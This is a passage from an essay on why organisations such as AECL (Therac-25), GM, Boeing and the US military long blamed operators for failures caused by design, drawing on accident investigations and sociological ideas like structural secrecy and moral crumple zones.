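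Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the message. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled asking whether AECL knew of any other overexposures and being told that it did not. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem able to give a patient an electric shock. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April.

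Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. The intercom now worked, and she heard him moaning. He died three weeks later, and the first Tyler patient died that summer.

Hager took the machine out of service and asked the operator to show him exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL soon measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

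### Why AECL's tests missed it

After the operator entered the prescription, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register changes. If the operator switched from X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and the software did not check that the two matched.

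An engineer who entered the data slowly would never see this. AECL had tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing but, when questioned, explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. More hours would have helped only if somebody had edited the screen as quickly as a practised operator did. Leveson notes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL took this reliability as proof of safety.

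The second Yakima accident, on 17 January 1987, had a different cause. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the position meant only for aligning the patient. The patient received about 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died in April. If the presses were timed at random, a tester would need about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing the fault at least once. An FDA official thought that this fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too, in which case AECL had redesigned the wrong part.

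The best example of a local explanation comes from a Therac-20 used for teaching at the University of Chicago. It blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students arrived, then worked normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, discovered that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the same bug that had caused those accidents. Nobody was hurt in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off. The centre had seen signs of the bug ever since it acquired the machine, but it had no obvious reason to connect a blown fuse with a burned patient in another state.

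### The users and the regulators

American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. On 15 April 1986, AECL filed its own report and wrote to every user with instructions to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. On 2 May, the FDA declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to write again, partly because the first letter had described neither the defect nor the hazard.

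The hospitals had been learning about the accidents mainly from one another. That summer they formed a users' group, and at its first meeting everyone complained about how little information they received. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Several hospitals had added their own safety devices, and AECL considered one of these devices, in Vancouver, redundant.

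Over the following months the FDA rejected several versions of AECL's repair plan as incomplete. After the second Yakima accident, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and this advice stood until August 1987. In March of that year, AECL, the hospitals and the regulators met and went through all six accidents together. A Canadian official recalled that they agreed in one day on what to do. By then AECL had announced that it would fit the potentiometer, 17 months after the Hamilton consultant recommended it.

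### The General Motors ignition switch

At AECL the reports came from different hospitals, while at General Motors (GM) they were scattered within one company. Some of GM's small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, had an ignition switch that turned too easily, so a bump from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The power steering and power brakes then stopped working. The airbags also switched off, which according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* was a feature intended for parked cars.

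MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM admitted the switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. GM took 11 years to act, then hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why. His team interviewed more than 230 people.

GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start but did not know that a stall disabled the airbags. They therefore classed the fault as a matter of "customer convenience", a phrase from Valukas's report quoted by GM Authority (2014). Staff generally believed that a driver whose engine stalled could steer to the side of the road, according to another passage of the report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group.

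This label determined what people asked about the fault. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that engineers debated in various committees whether any remedy was worth its cost, because they did not realise they were discussing a safety defect.

One of GM's committees existed partly to catch this kind of mistake. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), it included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would recognise when a problem in one part affected another. In March 2005 the committee received two "best solutions" for the stalls, neither of which improved the switch. GM had already told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains.

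From 2007, GM staff were also looking into Cobalts whose airbags had failed to open in crashes. GM's own databases held the information that connected these crashes to the switch, and people outside the company made the connection that same year. The Truth About Cars' *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (2014) describes a university's 26-page report on a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin. The investigators found from the car's data recorder that the ignition had been in the accessory position, and suggested this as one of two possible reasons the airbags had failed. The report was on GM's servers, but according to Valukas nobody at GM saw it until 2014.

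Collecting the crash reports in one file would not have been enough, because GM's parts records were misleading. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one and kept the same part number. Investigators later noticed that the accident data changed markedly with the 2008 model year. Since they believed all the cars had the same switch, they spent years looking for some other difference.

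### The fallacy of centrality

AECL's assurance to Yakima that there were apparently no similar cases is an example of the "fallacy of centrality". The sociologist Ron Westrum used this term for people's belief that they would know if something serious were happening in their field, which leads them to treat their own ignorance as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Westrum developed the idea in a study of how slowly doctors recognised that some parents were injuring their children. A doctor who saw one child with a broken arm could accept that the child had fallen. In the early 1960s, the paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues ran a year-long national survey. *The bones tell a story the child is too young*, a history of the diagnosis, records that 71 hospitals reported 302 cases and 77 district attorneys reported another 447.

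Disbelief was an obstacle as well as poor communication. *Still unseen and ignored* quotes Kempe as writing that many physicians found it hard to believe that parents could have attacked their children, and tried to put the suspicion out of their minds. Westrum had noticed something similar in his earlier work on meteorites. In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, he observes that members of the public had seen stones fall from the sky, but scientists had to be persuaded that it happened.

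How much silence proves depends on how many accidents get reported. If a fraction r of accidents reaches an official and n accidents have happened, the chance that the official has heard of none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

Leveson and Turner cite a government study from the 1980s which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. If 1% of accidents were reported, an official would have a 94% chance of hearing nothing after six accidents. If half were reported, the chance would be under 2%, so hearing nothing would be quite reassuring.

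### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked at the organisation instead of the individual. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work, the chain of command and the amount of paperwork keep people from knowing what others in the same organisation know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The idea comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite earlier problems with the joints of its booster rockets. A joint failed shortly after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

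*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes how engineers at a NASA centre in Alabama shared responsibility for the boosters with a contractor in Utah. A launch decision had to pass through four levels of review. NASA had also begun to contract out work it used to do itself, so many engineers spent their time on records and coordination. Vaughan had access to more than 9,000 pages of interviews and to the engineers' documents. In her account, the engineers judged the damage to the joints flight by flight and found it acceptable each time, and the officials above them relied on summaries of those judgements.

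Structural secrecy also describes GM fairly well. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), and he could hardly identify anyone who had made a decision. But a structure in which nobody is responsible can also suit the people who work in it, so structural secrecy is not always an innocent explanation.

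### What AECL already knew

Scattered information explains the hospitals' mistakes much better than AECL's. Each hospital knew about its own patients, but AECL heard from all the hospitals.

| Date | What AECL told the hospital | What AECL had already received |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta | The machine cannot run in electron mode without spreading the beam | No earlier report of an injury |
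| February 1986, Yakima | The machine did not cause the burn, and there are apparently no similar cases | Still's question, the Hamilton injury and probably the Marietta lawsuit |
| March 1986, Tyler | The machine cannot overdose a patient, and AECL knows of no such accidents | All of these, plus the letter from Yakima |

AECL probably knew about the lawsuit in February 1986, but the sources disagree on when it was notified. An FDA memo dates the notification to November 1985, while AECL said it received the papers in March 1986. The account of the last denial comes from Hager's recollection.

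One possible defence is that the information was scattered within AECL. FDA investigators noted that the company had no procedure for following up suspected accidents, and the support supervisor who answered Yakima may not have known what the engineers had learned in Hamilton. But he told the hospital that he had referred the matter to AECL's Hazards Committee, so the company had a group that could have put the reports together. Hager also remembered that the quality assurance manager was among those who told him there had been no other accidents. It is hard to believe that this manager had not heard of the Hamilton accident, since AECL had recalled the machine because of it.

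AECL may have thought of Hamilton as a switch problem it had solved, and of Yakima as a skin complaint. This seems the most plausible reading. If so, the problem was that AECL had settled on a cause for each case too soon. Reviewing closed cases together does little good if everyone trusts the explanations already recorded for them. Even if the switch had been to blame, Hamilton was still an overdose, so AECL's answer to Hager was wrong.

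AECL's confidence in its numbers would also have weakened the effect of any new report. In the earlier example, the doctors began at 1,000 to 1 against the machine being at fault, and three burns were enough to change their minds. AECL's safety analysis gave one particular computer failure a probability of 10⁻¹¹. An engineer who took that as the chance that the machine could overdose anyone would need nine such burns, more than the six injuries the Therac-25 caused, before thinking the machine was probably at fault.

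It is less clear how far AECL was protecting itself. The lawsuit gave it a motive, and its silence about the Hamilton injury looks suspicious. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about the company's management, so there is nothing comparable to the Post Office's internal papers. But AECL changed its position quickly once Hager could produce the error on demand, and it measured the overdose within two days of the second Tyler accident. A company that already knew about the fault would probably have been slower to confirm it.

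The view also explains GM's early years better than its later ones, but critics doubt that it explains even the early years. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that in the 1970s GM lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. Some people at GM therefore had reason to know that a stall was more than an inconvenience, though the engineers who handled the Cobalt may not have been among them.

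According to Valukas, GM staff knew by 2011 that there was a pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts and that the switch might be responsible. GM's outside lawyers had warned that a jury might punish the company for waiting so long, yet the investigation made little progress. The engineer who had changed the switch falsely told investigators that he had not. In 2013, an expert working for a family's lawyer took apart an old switch and a new one and showed that they differed. GM's investigation then covered the crashes, the airbags and the switch together, but the company still took another ten months to recall the cars.

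## The view that user error is often a fault of design

GM's advice to Cobalt drivers to lighten their key rings was sensible enough, but it implied that carrying a heavy key ring was the driver's mistake. Many people do, and GM could have fitted an ignition switch that was harder to turn.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, see the likelihood of a predictable use error as a property of the design, much like the strength of a bolt. A designer can estimate how many drivers will knock the key without knowing which ones. These specialists therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether the user or the machine caused a failure like this.

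Safety experts used to see error as the fault of the user. Dekker's *Employees* describes a study from before the Second World War in which an Oxford psychologist examined 50,000 injuries and blamed them mainly on workers' carelessness and inattention. "The human factor" then meant personal defects that made some people prone to accidents.

### Pilots and their controls

In 1947, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 errors that pilots made in operating aircraft controls. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022) says they collected the accounts through interviews and written reports. Fitts and Jones concluded that "pilot error" was a gap between how people assumed pilots worked and how pilots actually worked. A companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analysed 270 errors in reading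 instruments to help design better ones.

Another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, had already shown how designers could help prevent user error. Some wartime aircraft had two controls with different functions that looked alike and sat close together. According to UX Magazine, manufacturing constraints prevented Chapanis from moving them apart on existing aircraft, so he gave them different shapes that pilots could recognise by touch. Aircraft still have shape-coded controls.

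The 460 accounts cannot show how often pilots made errors, because Fitts and Jones asked only about flights on which something had gone wrong. Pilots describing their own mistakes may also have preferred to blame the cockpit. But the accounts can show whether different pilots keep making the same mistake with the same control, a pattern that carelessness alone would not easily explain.

*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) describes a later study in which drivers and computer users were asked similar questions. The categories for control errors fit their errors better than the categories for reading instruments did, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors. So it seems unlikely that the wartime pilots were unusually careless.

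### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor, so a single fault could trigger it in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with switches that adjusted the tail, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to use two cut-out switches.

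On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS more than 20 times.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of having told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One slow response doesn't establish how quickly pilots usually respond, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

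Airline pilots also had to deal with the other warnings that a faulty sensor set off, including a violently shaking control column, and most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed.

After Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in November 2018, Boeing assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane" (World Airline News, *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report*, 2018). It also drew attention to the crew's actions and the airline's failed maintenance (Fox Business, *Boeing cites airline error in Indonesian crash*, 2018). The maintenance had certainly failed, and Boeing noted that the aircraft had shown airspeed and altitude problems on all four flights in the previous three days (Centre for Aviation, *Boeing releases statement on Lion Air Flight 610 preliminary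 report*, 2018). Boeing also pointed out that the captain of the previous flight had used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser (a tail surface that moves on its own), but that the investigators did not say he had told the mechanics (FlightGlobal).

Boeing's best argument was that the Lion Air aircraft's previous crew had survived. AIN's *Report on Lion Air Flight 610 Raises More Questions* (2018) confirms that this crew overrode the same nose-down commands the day before the crash.

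On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One official argued that MCAS did not depend on a single sensor, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". The pilots replied that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed. They asked to be told about software that could take control of the aircraft away from them, not about every piece of software. The union's president later told Congress that Boeing should also have provided robust training for an MCAS failure.

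At the meeting, Boeing expected to finish changes to MCAS in perhaps six weeks. Fifteen weeks later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

Three crews are known to have faced the fault in flight, and two of them crashed. If 95% of competent crews could have handled it, the chance of at least two out of three failing would be

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

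The calculation is rough, because two of the crews flew the same aircraft and other crews may have recovered without anyone hearing about it. But the result makes it hard to believe that almost any competent crew would have coped. In addition, the Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions on what to do.

The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), addressed this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", as quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. He stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it neither blames nor clears them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists a recommendation that Boeing change the design, procedures or training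 where necessary to reduce the danger when pilots do not behave as Boeing assumed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, and said that both organisations had overemphasised the pilots' role. Democratic staff wrote the report, but Boeing itself has acknowledged that its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were wrong, according to CBS News. An unfinished FAA review still found that Boeing had complied with every certification requirement, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). The rules had allowed Boeing to rely on its assumptions without properly testing them.

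### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or the patient sets. If the patient gets the wrong dose, the person who entered the numbers is an obvious suspect.

Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of harmful events involving infusion pumps. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among them, though a report of a death does not prove that the pump caused it. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls over the same period. Fourteen were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and 70 were in the class below.

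The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) accepts that user error may explain some of the reported adverse events, but concludes that many were related to poor design and engineering, which either caused harm directly or contributed to the user's error. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. The agency doesn't estimate how many supposed user errors were design faults, so its review doesn't show that most of them were.

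Some pumps did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the dose depended on weight, a nurse who entered a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154, into a field meant for kilograms would give about 2.2 times the intended dose. The nurse would have entered the wrong number, but a unit label on the screen could have prevented the mistake.

Another fault, called key bounce, made a pump occasionally register one keystroke as two. A nurse who typed 10 could get 100, a tenfold overdose. The device is at fault, but the overdose could easily look like a use error afterwards. *Unreliable numbers* warns that when a device mishandles what someone enters, its log may record the result as the operator's instruction. An investigator who trusted the log would then seem to have solid evidence that the nurse had made the error.

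The FDA admitted that dealing with pump failures case by case had not worked. It asked manufacturers for more design information before approval and recommended that they test pumps where people would use them, such as in a hospital or a home. The agency later declared on its web page *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* that it had successfully carried out the initiative of that name, but this is not evidence that fewer patients came to harm.

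### The moral crumple zone

Automation makes it harder to attribute fault, because the operator may have little control until something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, absorbs the blame, which protects the technology rather than a person.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The wings' angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose,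 which was the correct response, the warning started again.

American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors. It had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

Elish argues that certification encourages this. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and long periods of automation give them less practice at flying. Boeing similarly counted on pilots as the backup for MCAS. People who give AI agents broad permissions may end up in the same position as those pilots.

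In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the self-driving mode had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. There were questions about whether she had been watching her phone, so she may have been negligent even though the software failed.

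The idea describes these cases persuasively, but Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, and does not measure how often operators take the blame. She accepts that the Therac-25 is a counterexample, because the press blamed the machine. She attributes this to the accidents coming to light slowly, after investigators had found the fault. She concedes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

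### How often investigators name people

Holden (2009), in *People or systems?*, observed that experts had largely abandoned theories that blame accidents on individuals, but organisations still managed safety according to those theories.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most harmful incidents in three states. It sorted each contributing factor by the part of the health system it concerned, such as people, tools or the organisation. Of 1,458 classifications, 677 (about 47%) concerned people, while only 19% concerned the organisation. In 32 investigations, all the factors named were about people. Almost all the investigators said they had taken a systems approach.

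Only 6% of the recommended remedies were strong, meaning that they changed equipment or procedures without relying on staff to behave differently. 43% were weak ones, such as more training.

This finding does not show how often hospitals wrongly blame staff, because the "people" category includes poor communication between colleagues and the patient's own condition, and an investigator who names a person may be right. Medical devices were the main problem in only eight incidents. The study does suggest that investigators who rely on interviews and documents, as they often do, find people's actions more easily than the conditions behind them. Bowditch and colleagues recommend that investigators also watch or simulate the work.

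### The case against blaming the design

Some operators are negligent. A nurse who skips a check to leave early has made a choice, and so has a driver who watches a film at the wheel. In SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, Dominic Cooper objects to colleagues who claim that the system causes every error and that a person can never be at fault. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why some people cut corners while others in the same job do not.

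Designers cannot anticipate everything, and safeguards can create new problems. An extra alarm may help with one failure and distract the operator during another. The 737 MAX crews had too many warnings, and Therac-25 operators saw error messages so often that they learned to press "proceed".

The view also has a logical difficulty, because a designer could always have done something to prevent an error. If that is enough to make an error a design fault, every error is one, and the term doesn't help a maker decide which reports should lead to a redesign. But "human error" has the same weakness. In O'Reilly's *Steven Shorrock on the myth of human error*, Shorrock, a human-factors specialist, says he thinks the common claim that human error causes 70% to 90% of aircraft accidents explains nothing, because people are part of every such system.

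### A test for use errors

A use error should count against the design if many competent people with the same training and information would have made the same error, and a cheap safeguard was available. This applies even if the operator was also careless.

"Many" has to include slips that are rare for any one person, like the Audi drivers' pedal errors. Suppose hospitals have 20,000 pumps with an unclear weight field, and staff enter 500 weights a year on each. If one entry in 100,000 is in the wrong unit and goes unnoticed, there will be 100 such errors a year. A nurse who enters 1,000 weights a year would make this mistake about once a century. If one in 50 of the errors causes an injury that costs $1 million, a new screen that prevents the errors is worth up to $2 million a year.

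A maker can look at who makes the errors to judge whether the design is at fault. If three nurses out of 500 make most of the errors with a pump, the hospital should look at those nurses first. If the errors are spread across the staff, the pump is more likely to be at fault. The maker can also run trials, provided it tests enough people. If one competent pilot in ten responds too slowly, a trial with five pilots has a 59% chance of missing the problem. A trial needs 29 pilots for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

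| Use error | Would many competent people do the same? | Was there a cheap safeguard? | Does it count against the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot moves the wrong one of two similar controls | Yes | Yes, different shapes | Yes |
| Nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms | Yes, occasionally | Yes, a clear label | Yes |
| 737 MAX crew fails to stop MCAS in time | Probably | Yes, telling pilots about MCAS | Yes |
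| Uber safety driver does not brake | Probably, if attention drifts | Probably, leaving automatic braking on | Yes, though the driver may also be at fault |
| Air France pilot keeps the nose up in a stall | Unclear | Partly, replacing the sensors sooner | Partly |
| Nurse skips a required check to leave early | No, if the check is practical | Depends on the pump | Usually not |

Pedal misapplication also fits the test, with the shift-lock as the safeguard.

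The second question is harder to answer fairly. Almost any safeguard looks obvious after an accident, so investigators should ask what the maker knew when it could still have acted, and who would have paid for the safeguard. A few lines about MCAS in the flight manual would have cost Boeing almost nothing to print. But one of Boeing's main aims was to sell the MAX as an aircraft that did not require simulator training, and telling pilots about a system that could push the nose down might have put that aim at risk and hurt sales.

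## What has made organisations accept operators' reports

Organisations that wrongly blame operators usually change their minds, but this can take from a few months to about twenty years. The delay might be shorter if the operator can reproduce the failure on demand or offer measurements instead of impressions. It might also help if a senior officer or politician takes the operator's side, if the operator goes over the maker's head or refuses to use the equipment, or if a court or other outside body can compel a change. A maker may also find it easier to admit a fault that is cheap to fix.

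Reproducing or measuring a fault should help an operator mainly when the report is true, whereas pressure from a patron or a boycott can help a mistaken operator just as much. In the US Navy's dispute over gunnery around 1900, good evidence achieved little without pressure. In the later complaints about pilots' oxygen, pressure got results before anyone knew the cause.

### William Sims and naval gunnery

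In the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy fired 9,500 shots at fairly close range and hit with 121 of them, about 1.3%. The historian Morison (1950) describes the old method of aiming. A gun pointer fixed the barrel at the angle for the estimated range, waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time.

That year, the British captain Percy Scott noticed that one of his gun pointers was more accurate than the rest because that man worked the elevating gear back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gear ratio on his ship's guns so that every pointer could do this. He also remounted the telescopic sights, which had been recoiling into the pointers' eyes.

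William Sims, a junior American officer, learned this method, continuous-aim firing, from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports, with hit records from Scott's ships and his own. He also reported that the Navy's standard elevating gear was often too slow and that its few telescopic sights had crosswires so thick that they hid the target.

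At first, nobody replied to Sims. He then sent copies to other officers and deliberately used shocking language, so that the reports would be dangerous to leave in a file. The Bureau of Ordnance, which later made the Mark 14 torpedo, then replied. Its chief wrote that American equipment was as good as British equipment, so the men must be at fault, and the ships' officers were responsible for training them. He added that continuous-aim firing was impossible.

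In the bureau's test, five men could not work the elevating gear of a six-inch gun hard enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the test was done on land, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to swing the gun themselves. At sea, a heavy gun tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, so the man aiming it needs much less force. Gun crews on Scott's ships and some American ones were already compensating for the roll, which the bureau believed its test had shown to be impossible.

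Sims had measurements and a demonstration that others could repeat, but neither persuaded the bureau. He finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, a very unusual step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. In 1899, five ships had fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, one gunner hit a target at the same range 15 times in a minute. Comparing one good gunner with five ships exaggerates the improvement, but it was clearly very large.

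Morison thinks the bureau's men honestly disbelieved the figures, but also that they identified with equipment they had designed and with the Navy's settled way of life. He concludes that only an outside force could break the deadlock. Morison was Sims's son-in-law, yet even he says that Sims argued so aggressively that self-respecting men could not give in without looking weak or wrong. A more tactful officer with the same records might have persuaded the bureau without the President's intervention.

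### The F-22 and the crash in Alaska

Pilots of the F-22, a US Air Force fighter, breathe through a system that takes air from the engines and concentrates the oxygen in it. From about 2008, more of them reported symptoms of hypoxia, in which the body's tissues get too little oxygen. The House Armed Services Committee's *F-22 Pilot Physiological Issues* (2013), a hearing record, gives six incidents between 2003 and April 2008 and at least 12 in the following three years. Hypoxia causes confusion, so the pilot may be a poor witness. It is also hard to distinguish from hyperventilation (breathing too much), which a pilot who fears hypoxia may start without noticing.

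In November 2010, Captain Jeff Haney died when his F-22 crashed in Alaska. The aircraft had warned of overheating, which shuts off the engine air to the system that supplies the cockpit. An Air Force board blamed Haney for not pulling out of a dive in time. It concluded that he had been concentrating on restoring his oxygen, had stopped scanning his instruments properly, and had become disoriented without realising it.

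The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of the USAF Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AIB) Report* (2013) concluded that the facts in the board's report did not support its opinion. It argued that a pilot has to be flying the aircraft to be disoriented in the sense the board meant, yet the board had also found that the pilot, Haney, made no deliberate control inputs for 39 seconds. The assessment also found that the board had not adequately explained why it ruled out hypoxia or sudden incapacitation, and that 60 of the 109 references in the board's report were wrong or did not lead to the information cited.

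The reviewers asked only whether the report contained "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard in the Air Force's rules. They decided that it lacked such evidence, but they did not clear Haney. The Air Force disagreed, and Hardeman reports that it declined to reopen the investigation and had the board rewrite its report for clarity. The inspector general could recommend a new look at the evidence but could not require one.

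The Air Force later redesigned the ring that Haney would have had to pull for emergency oxygen, according to *Report Shows No Protection for F-22 Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns*, an article by POGO, a campaign group that investigates government. Captain Josh Wilson, who became hypoxic in an F-22 in 2011, also had trouble with the ring and recalled that he could not remember where it was. If oxygen-starved pilots are likely to forget where the emergency oxygen is, the design is at least partly to blame, whatever the board concluded about Haney.

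### How the Air Force found the vest

The Air Force grounded the F-22 from May to September 2011, then resumed flying it without having found the cause of the incidents. In January 2012, Wilson and another pilot, Major Jeremy Gordon, stopped flying it. In May they appeared on television as whistleblowers protected by a member of Congress. CBS News' *Military whistleblowers express fears over safety and health* quotes the general in charge of the fleet, who thought the risk was low enough to keep flying but admitted, "I just have not found the problem yet".

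Two members of Congress then obtained figures from the Air Force. *Sen. Warner, Rep. Kinzinger release new information on F-22 probe* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2012) gives a rate of 26.43 hypoxia-like incidents per 100,000 flight hours for the F-22 and describes this as at least ten times the rate for any other Air Force aircraft. However, the accompanying table lists a rate of 2.96 for one version of the F-16, which makes the F-22's rate about nine times as high. At the hearing that September, the committee's chairman gave rates of 13 for the F-22 up to May 2011 and 7.5 for the F-16. The two sets of figures cover different periods and probably use different definitions. The F-22 has the highest rate in both, but it is unclear how much worse it was.

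Later in May, the Defense Secretary restricted F-22 flights. The most useful technical help was already on its way through Major Marsha Mitchum, an Air Force flight surgeon who had been doing her own research with Duke University and a Navy centre in Florida. Through her, the Navy's experimental diving unit joined the investigation. Major General Charles Lyon, head of the Air Force's task force, called this a decisive moment.

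Pilots wore a pressure vest to help them breathe at high altitude and withstand hard turns. A faulty valve let the vest inflate when it should not have, and it then stayed partly inflated and restricted their breathing. Before it found this fault, the Air Force had wrongly suspected contaminants and installed a charcoal filter in 2011. The filter made the problem worse, and Boeing's tests found that it increased breathing resistance beyond acceptable limits.

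In July 2012, the Defense Department announced that pilots had been getting too little oxygen and that contamination was not to blame. Lyon told the House Armed Services Committee that there had been no unexplained incidents in more than 10,000 flights since 8 March. There had been 11 in fewer than 10,000 flights before that. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of no unexplained incidents in that many flights would have been about e⁻¹¹, or one in 60,000.

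The run without unexplained incidents is weaker evidence that the vest and filter were the whole cause. It began about two months before the Air Force removed the filter, and it leaves out any incidents that investigators could explain. The Air Force had also recorded six incidents on the ground, and a vest that restricts breathing in flight does not obviously explain those. NASA's reviewers agreed that the vest had contributed, along with too much oxygen at low altitude, acceleration and other weaknesses in the system. They also found that pilots had come to accept difficulty breathing and a persistent cough as a normal part of flying the F-22, so the early reports had probably understated the problem.

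According to POGO, Wilson's superiors removed him from a promotion list, reviewed his flight status and reprimanded him after he refused to fly. In 2014, the Defense Department's inspector general found that his commander had punished him for refusing to fly, and that this was not retaliation for speaking out. The inspector general also accepted that Wilson had reason to believe the aircraft was dangerous, and the commander himself had doubts about its safety.

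### The T-45 instructors

The US Navy received similar complaints about the T-45, the jet it uses to train pilots. The number of reports more than tripled between 2014 and 2016. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *CPF Comprehensive Review Report*, the Navy's own review, records that on 30 March 2017 the head of one training wing thought the Navy's engineers were trying to shift the blame from the aircraft to the aircrew's behaviour.

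The next day, 51 of the 129 aircrew due to fly cancelled their flights. Engineers visited the training bases on 3 and 4 April and told instructors that they were probably hyperventilating. The engineers said there was no evidence of contaminants, so the cause had to be something else. The first news story appeared on 4 April. On 5 April the Navy stopped T-45 flights for three days, and later extended the pause indefinitely.

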